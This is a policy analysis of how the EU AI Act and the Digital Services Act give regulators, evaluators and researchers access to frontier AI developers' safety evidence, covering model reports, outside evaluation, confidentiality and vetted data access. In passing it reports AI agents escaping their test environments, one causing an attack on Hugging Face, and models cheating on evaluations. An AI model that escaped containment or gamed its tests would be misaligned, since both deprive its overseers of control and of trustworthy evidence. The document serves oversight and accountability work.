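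2. It describes the test in a model report. Measure 7.3 covers how the developer ran and scored the test, how it elicited the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with human baselines. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
3. It justifies the release in the same report. Under Measure 7.2, it explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgement.
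4. It gives the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.
5. It publishes a summary under Measure 10.2, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

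| Evidence | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores and comparisons | A high-level description |
| Scoring rule and elicitation settings | A description | Whatever the developer chooses to add |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | None required |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification | None required |
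| Safety framework | The unredacted text | A summary, with removals |

Five samples are enough to show the AI Office what a test looks like, but not to find rare problems. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would include at least one case of cheating about 41% of the time, compared with about 5% if it cheated in 1% of runs. At the 1% rate, the office would need 299 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a case. Its right to ask for a larger sample is therefore more useful than the five-sample minimum.

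The code also produces evidence about a developer's conduct. The developer must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it, and each update must include a log of what changed and why. Such a log would help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must also review whether it has followed its framework and record any instances where it did not. Measure 1.4 requires it to send only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for that review.

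### The confidentiality rules

Article 78, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets, confidential business information and source code they receive. It makes an exception where EU trade-secret law already permits disclosure, such as to reveal misconduct in the public interest.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not a summary of their test results. Whether test results are published depends on the code of practice, which a company can decline to sign.

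Critics think the confidentiality rules favour companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published an argument that a company can often block disclosure merely by claiming that something is secret, while a regulator must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". The first claim is stronger. The second overstates the regulator's burden, because the Act uses "strictly necessary" to limit which data authorities may request, not what they may disclose.

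*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a version for disclosure and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a secret when an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company a chance to object. But these rules apply to documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings that could end in a fine, not to model reports that developers submit routinely.

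### Independent outside evaluation

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft of the code called for parties such as the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators to test models independently before release. Under Appendix 3.5 of the final version, the developer must find qualified independent evaluators itself and have them test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions to this requirement.

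A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. This makes sense for a minor update, but the developer is the first to make the comparison. The comparison also relies partly on benchmark scores, according to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a benchmark could miss new behaviour that an outside evaluator might find.

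A company can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because there are few experienced evaluators and several are already busy inside OpenAI. A company could make a shortage worse by offering terms that serious evaluators would refuse. It must justify either exception in its model report but need not mention it in the public summary.

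When evaluators do take part, Appendix 3.4 calls for adequate access, information and time. Its examples of access include activations, gradients, word probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but not every evaluator must get all of these. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code does not explain when each is required. They proposed their three access levels partly to fill this gap, but the levels do not bind the AI Office.

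The guideline of 20 business days is clearer, but companies have often given evaluators much less time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a developer doesn't publicly explain why it gave only a few days, outsiders can't judge whether the test was narrow enough to need no more time or whether the evaluator narrowed it to fit the deadline, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra.

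The AI Office is still working out who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the office's plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It will have to decide whether free computing power from a developer counts as such influence, because even evaluators who refuse payment often depend on it.

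Publication rights are also unsettled. Measure 7.4 has developers include available outside reports in the model report and leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. An evaluator who has signed a restrictive contract may therefore gain little. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. Its questions included what embedded evaluators should be able to publish, and on what grounds and for how long a developer might delay publication. OpenAI and its evaluators had just settled the same questions by private contract.

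### Demanding documents and testing models

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and other information from developers. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists.

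Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it for such an evaluation, as well as the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators this level of access, but OpenAI has not yet given it to them. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing, which would make it harder for a company to train later models to pass the same tests.

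The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. A developer may object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but it cannot choose the expert. The Commission must consider contracts the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months when it judges independence. It does not have to reject everyone with such a contract. A strict ban could exclude METR, Apollo and most others who have tested unreleased models.

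These experts could see far more than an invited evaluator but might be able to disclose much less publicly. They must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings. METR could tell the public when it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but an expert who reached the same conclusion for the Commission would need the Commission to announce it.

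Companies that ignore a request, mislead the Commission or refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market.

### How far the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by then.

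It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under some other parts of the Act, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Providers of general-purpose models, however, can be fined for failing to answer a request under Article 91, so Mondaq's reading is plausible, though untested.

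The Commission sent one set of requests, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. The other set was about safety. In it, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission did not name the recipients and has not published the replies.

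By mid-September the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests. As of early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have evaluated any of these models under Article 92, appointed an outside expert to do so, or fined any of their developers.

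The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under this reading, the Act would cover the attack but not necessarily the weeks of warning signs before it. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, so a company may challenge even this limited reading.

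### What researchers and civil society can get

Under the code, the published summary is the only part of a model report available to everyone. Measure 3.5 also calls for developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their released models, including chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

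The same measure comes close to the safe harbour that campaigners have sought since 2024. A developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model in good faith or publishing what they find. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Anthropic's general disclosure policy has no such deadline, so evaluators may want to ask which rules apply. The measure does not protect uninvited researchers.

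Outsiders can also try to persuade the regulator to act. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A researcher could give panel members evidence, but has no right to make them issue an alert or to see the evidence they receive in return. Virkkunen convened the panel on October 9 to discuss the escaped agents. Punto Informatico reports that the panel advised the AI Office on its requests, but no formal alert is publicly known.

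Article 89(2) gives a specific right to complain only to downstream providers, which are businesses or other bodies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. If a provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the Commission must let the provider express its views before deciding to close the proceedings. A downstream provider does not have to make a profit, so an advocacy group that offers the public a chatbot built on Claude might qualify. Nobody appears to have tried this. The AI Office also runs a general complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, but using them does not entitle anyone to see the developer's evidence.

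#### Requests for documents

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, lets anyone who lives in the EU, and any organisation registered there, request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest, but it must release any part that no exception covers. Applicants whose requests are refused can ask for a review and then go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman.

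As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known requests for a model report or an unredacted safety framework, and no publicly known decisions on such requests. It is hard to predict how the Commission would reconcile such a request with Article 78, but other fields have useful precedents.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release study reports that drug companies had submitted to get their products approved, because the companies had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm them. A model report resembles those study reports because a company submits both to show a regulator that its product is acceptably safe. The comparison is weaker for transcripts of a biology or hacking test, which could help an attacker. In competition cases, by contrast, the court has let the Commission presume that releasing its investigation files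 would do harm. Researchers may therefore have a better chance of obtaining a routine model report than OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face attack.

A narrow request would also be easier to defend. The number of times a developer ran a test, or the dates the AI Office received the developer's model reports, would reveal little to a competitor. A refusal would still be informative, because the Commission would have to give a reason, which the applicant could challenge.

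### Would developers be less candid in public?

The main argument for confidential reporting is that developers will tell a regulator things they would not publish. A company has reason to write less if it expects journalists, competitors and plaintiffs to read its report, and California has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The Act gives a slightly different explanation. *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality as a way to ensure trustful cooperation between public authorities, and also mentions trade secrets and security.

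There is little evidence so far that confidentiality makes developers' reports complete. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because the companies did not know what their agents were doing. Confidentiality cannot fix that problem, but outside investigators sometimes can. METR and Redwood, for example, noticed the missing Hugging Face transcripts.

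The opposing argument is that if a report is secret, only the regulator can contest it. If the AI Office accepts a weak test or overlooks a bad scoring rule, no academic can point out the mistake, and a group that wants a different remedy cannot show that the existing one failed. The office can bring in outside experts, but they would also work in confidence. This seems the stronger argument for numbers of runs, confidence intervals and the terms of outside evaluations, because a developer loses little by publishing them. It is weaker for attack transcripts and training methods.

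The AI Office could keep the full reports confidential and still publish a register of the ones it has received. For each model, the register could list the report's date, the outside evaluators, the access and time they had, and any exception the developer claimed. Civil society groups could then see which developers were skipping outside evaluation and ask the Commission why it had accepted their reasons.

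## The European right of researchers to platform data

Researchers have no right to see the model reports that developers send to the AI Office under the AI Act. They have a stronger claim under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lawmakers wrote mainly for social media, marketplaces and search engines. Under Article 40, a national regulator can require a very large online platform or search engine to give non-public data to researchers the regulator has approved ("vetted researchers"). "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined the list of very large services on August 31, 2026, and the extra duties for those services will apply to it from January 2027.

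### From application to publication

The detailed rules for non-public data are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. A request goes through the following steps:

1. The researcher decides what to ask for. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, with suggested ways of sharing it. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers can request data that it omits.
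2. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. For most large companies that country is Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish regulator, lists seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, ask only for what the project needs, pursue a purpose the law allows, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
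3. The regulator in the company's country decides within 80 working days, or explains why it needs longer. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the dates and conditions of access, and publishes an overview.
4. The company has 15 days to propose a change. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions, but not an automatic refusal.
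5. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can also go to court.
6. The company provides the data, either by sending a copy or through a secure environment that the researcher can work in but not copy from. It must also supply whatever the researcher needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.
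7. The researcher publishes the results within a reasonable time after the project ends.

If every stage takes as long as the rules allow, the process lasts about 33 weeks, not counting extensions, public holidays or lawsuits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a researcher could easily receive data about a model that few people still use.

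The company has no right to approve the researcher's text. The regulator may consider proposed non-disclosure agreements when it sets the conditions of access, so researchers could still face limits on what they reveal, but the company does not set those limits alone. Freelance journalists and litigants generally cannot apply because they do not belong to a research organisation. An advocacy group may qualify if it carries out scientific research as part of a public-interest mission.

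### Using the data to test a remedy

The law allows vetted researchers to access data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security, minors or users' mental well-being. They can also use it to assess the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of a company's measures against those risks (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*). The centre, which is part of the Commission, joins the two purposes with "and/or" in its *FAQs* (2025), so a researcher should be able to request data solely to check whether a safeguard works.

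This right covers research into many hypotheses about interventions. For example, a researcher could hypothesise that OpenAI's break reminder for teenagers shortens conversations. OpenAI's figures on the reminder lacked a comparison group, so the researcher could request the results of any A/B test, in which a company randomly shows a feature to some users and not others. The delegated regulation lists A/B tests among the data researchers can request.

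A gradual launch would also help if OpenAI never ran such a test. Suppose the share of very long conversations fell from 8% to 5% in countries that got the reminder first, and from 8% to 7% in countries that didn't have it yet. The reminder would account for about two percentage points of the fall if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Article 40 does not let researchers require a company to run a new experiment. If they think a different reminder would work better and OpenAI has never tried it, the company can truthfully reply that it has no data on it.

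### What Meta's election studies could and could not do

Before the DSA, researchers depended on companies' voluntary schemes, which limited what they could study, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The most ambitious of these was Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. Meta chose two lead academics, who recruited the others, and its own staff handled the raw data. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over their papers, the first of which appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

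Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". He thought it was a poor model for future work, partly because outsiders could not ask for data they did not know existed.

| | Meta's election studies | Article 40, non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers | Meta and the academics it picked | A regulator, using published criteria |
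| How researchers learn what data exists | From Meta's staff | From a catalogue the company must publish |
| Who analyses the raw data | Meta's staff | The researchers, on the regulator's conditions |
| New experiments on users | Yes, with their consent | No |
| If the company says no | The study does not happen | The regulator decides, and can be backed by fines |

In one of the studies, some Facebook users saw a chronological feed for three months, with no detectable effect on political polarisation. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual feed during the experiment to reduce misinformation. The comparison between the two groups could still be sound, but the result may not apply to Meta's normal feed. Under Article 40 researchers can request changelogs, which would make such a problem easier to spot.

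Meta's scheme nevertheless had one advantage, which is that a cooperating company can randomly assign users to a new safeguard. This produces stronger evidence than records of what the company did on its own. The legal right is most useful for checking measures that a company has already introduced, especially when the company doesn't want them checked.

### The first year of requests

The new procedure has started slowly. The European Commission reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Applications made after late January were still within the 80-day waiting period on that date, so the number is weak evidence of how strict the regulators are.

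The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is one team's own account of applying for TikTok data. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and was refused on February 19. The application failed five of the seven criteria, including those on independence from commercial interests and on security and confidentiality. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot on data access, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. Less specialised researchers may find the paperwork even harder.

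In the first half of 2026, the Irish regulator had yet to issue a reasoned request, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* by the Irish law firm Matheson. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, which would imply at least one approval. But as of early December, the total number of approvals was not publicly known, and no published study had relied on non-public data obtained this way.

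### The decision against X

Researchers have made more progress with public data. Article 40(12) lets them request publicly visible data, such as posts, directly from the platform. They don't need to be vetted by a regulator or affiliated with a research organisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing this kind of access.

The Commission found that X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low limits on the amount of data and banned eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public content. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence. For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.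 It told the Commission that three employees, all part-time, assessed requests.

The decision also set standards that other companies will find hard to ignore. The Commission rejected fees that restrict access and requirements that researchers live in the EU. It treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, according to the German outlet netzpolitik.org in *Digital Services Act*.

On July 15, 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to permit scraping by eligible researchers, speed up its reviews and provide free access through its data interface. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomes these promises but notes that the published details are too few to show how X will treat applicants, so researchers will have to apply again to find out.

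Researchers can also sue for access. On February 17 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court treated Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. The regulator decides on access to non-public data, so a rejected applicant would presumably have to challenge the regulator instead of the company.

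### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company has four months from notification to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

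No other chatbot had been added by October 18, when Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) listed the August additions as the latest. *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicts that makers of other assistants that search the web will study the decision closely.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. OpenAI could counter that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission says it can examine the functionalities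 behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves room for the broader view.

If the broader view prevails, the delegated regulation's examples suggest that researchers could request:

- records of what users asked, what ChatGPT answered and which sources it cited
- data on how ChatGPT personalises answers and targets advertisements
- changelogs for its safety filters
- results from tests of new features before launch

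Under the narrower view, researchers could request the same kinds of record only for conversations that used search. That would exclude much of what matters for mental health, since someone may have a long conversation about suicide without triggering a web search.

The right to public data is harder to apply to a chatbot because most of its output appears in private conversations. Researchers could argue that answers anyone can get by typing a question are publicly accessible, and that OpenAI therefore cannot ban researchers from collecting them automatically. The decision against X supports their view on scraping, but it concerned posts that already existed.

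### Are internal evaluations "data"?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. That definition would exclude a transcript of a safety test or a memo on whether to release a model. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, interprets the word much more broadly, including "internal documentation".

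The wording of Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, can be read for or against giving researchers the results of companies' tests. Paragraph 3 requires companies to explain the "testing" of their algorithmic systems to regulators, while paragraph 4 gives researchers "access to data". A company could argue that lawmakers meant testing to be disclosed only to regulators. Researchers could reply that paragraph 3 concerns explanations, and that test results are data. The researchers have the better argument, because the delegated regulation expressly includes results from tests of new features before their deployment. No court or regulator is publicly known to have settled the point.

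Even on the broad reading, a request must concern a systemic risk of the designated service, so some evaluation results would be much easier to obtain than others.

| OpenAI's records | Argument for access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test of a break reminder | The regulation names A/B tests, and well-being is a listed risk | The reminder may belong to chat, not search |
| Scores and transcripts from tests of replies to distressed users | They show whether a safeguard against a listed risk works | OpenAI may deny that they are "data" |
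| GPT-6 Astra's biology tests | Public security is a listed risk | They test the model rather than the search service, and could help an attacker |
| Transcripts of the Hugging Face attack | They bear on public security | Most came from a model that was never part of ChatGPT |

Access to evidence of how policies are implemented is uncertain for the same reason. The regulation's examples include changelogs and content-moderation records, but not records of decisions about capability thresholds. The list of examples is not complete, so a researcher could still request such records.

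### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing ChatGPT records, because people tell chatbots things they would never post in public. Unlike research on donated chat logs, access under Article 40 does not require each user's consent. Researchers who want personal data must therefore show a legal basis for using it and an assessment of the risks. The regulator can require them to work in a secure environment that logs their access. These precautions reduce the danger of a leak, but researchers would still read private conversations. Totals from an A/B test would be enough to answer many questions about safeguards, and regulators should insist on them in those cases.

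Companies also fear that access will expose their trade secrets. The regulation addresses this by changing how researchers get the data before considering whether to refuse access. This works well for user statistics, which can stay on the company's servers. It works less well for a scoring rule or a safety filter, because a researcher who has read it could reveal how it works without copying anything. A regulator that usually deals with social media may struggle to judge whether a trade secret is at risk, though it can consult independent experts.

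Complying also takes skilled staff, and a company may have to prepare data it has never organised for outsiders. The regulation limits this burden by letting companies reuse existing documentation for their catalogues and by requiring researchers to show that they need the data they request. It does not settle who pays for a secure environment, which could be expensive if researchers want to analyse millions of conversations. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a university. For researchers, time may be a larger burden than money, since they can spend months preparing an application and waiting for a decision, and the application can still fail.
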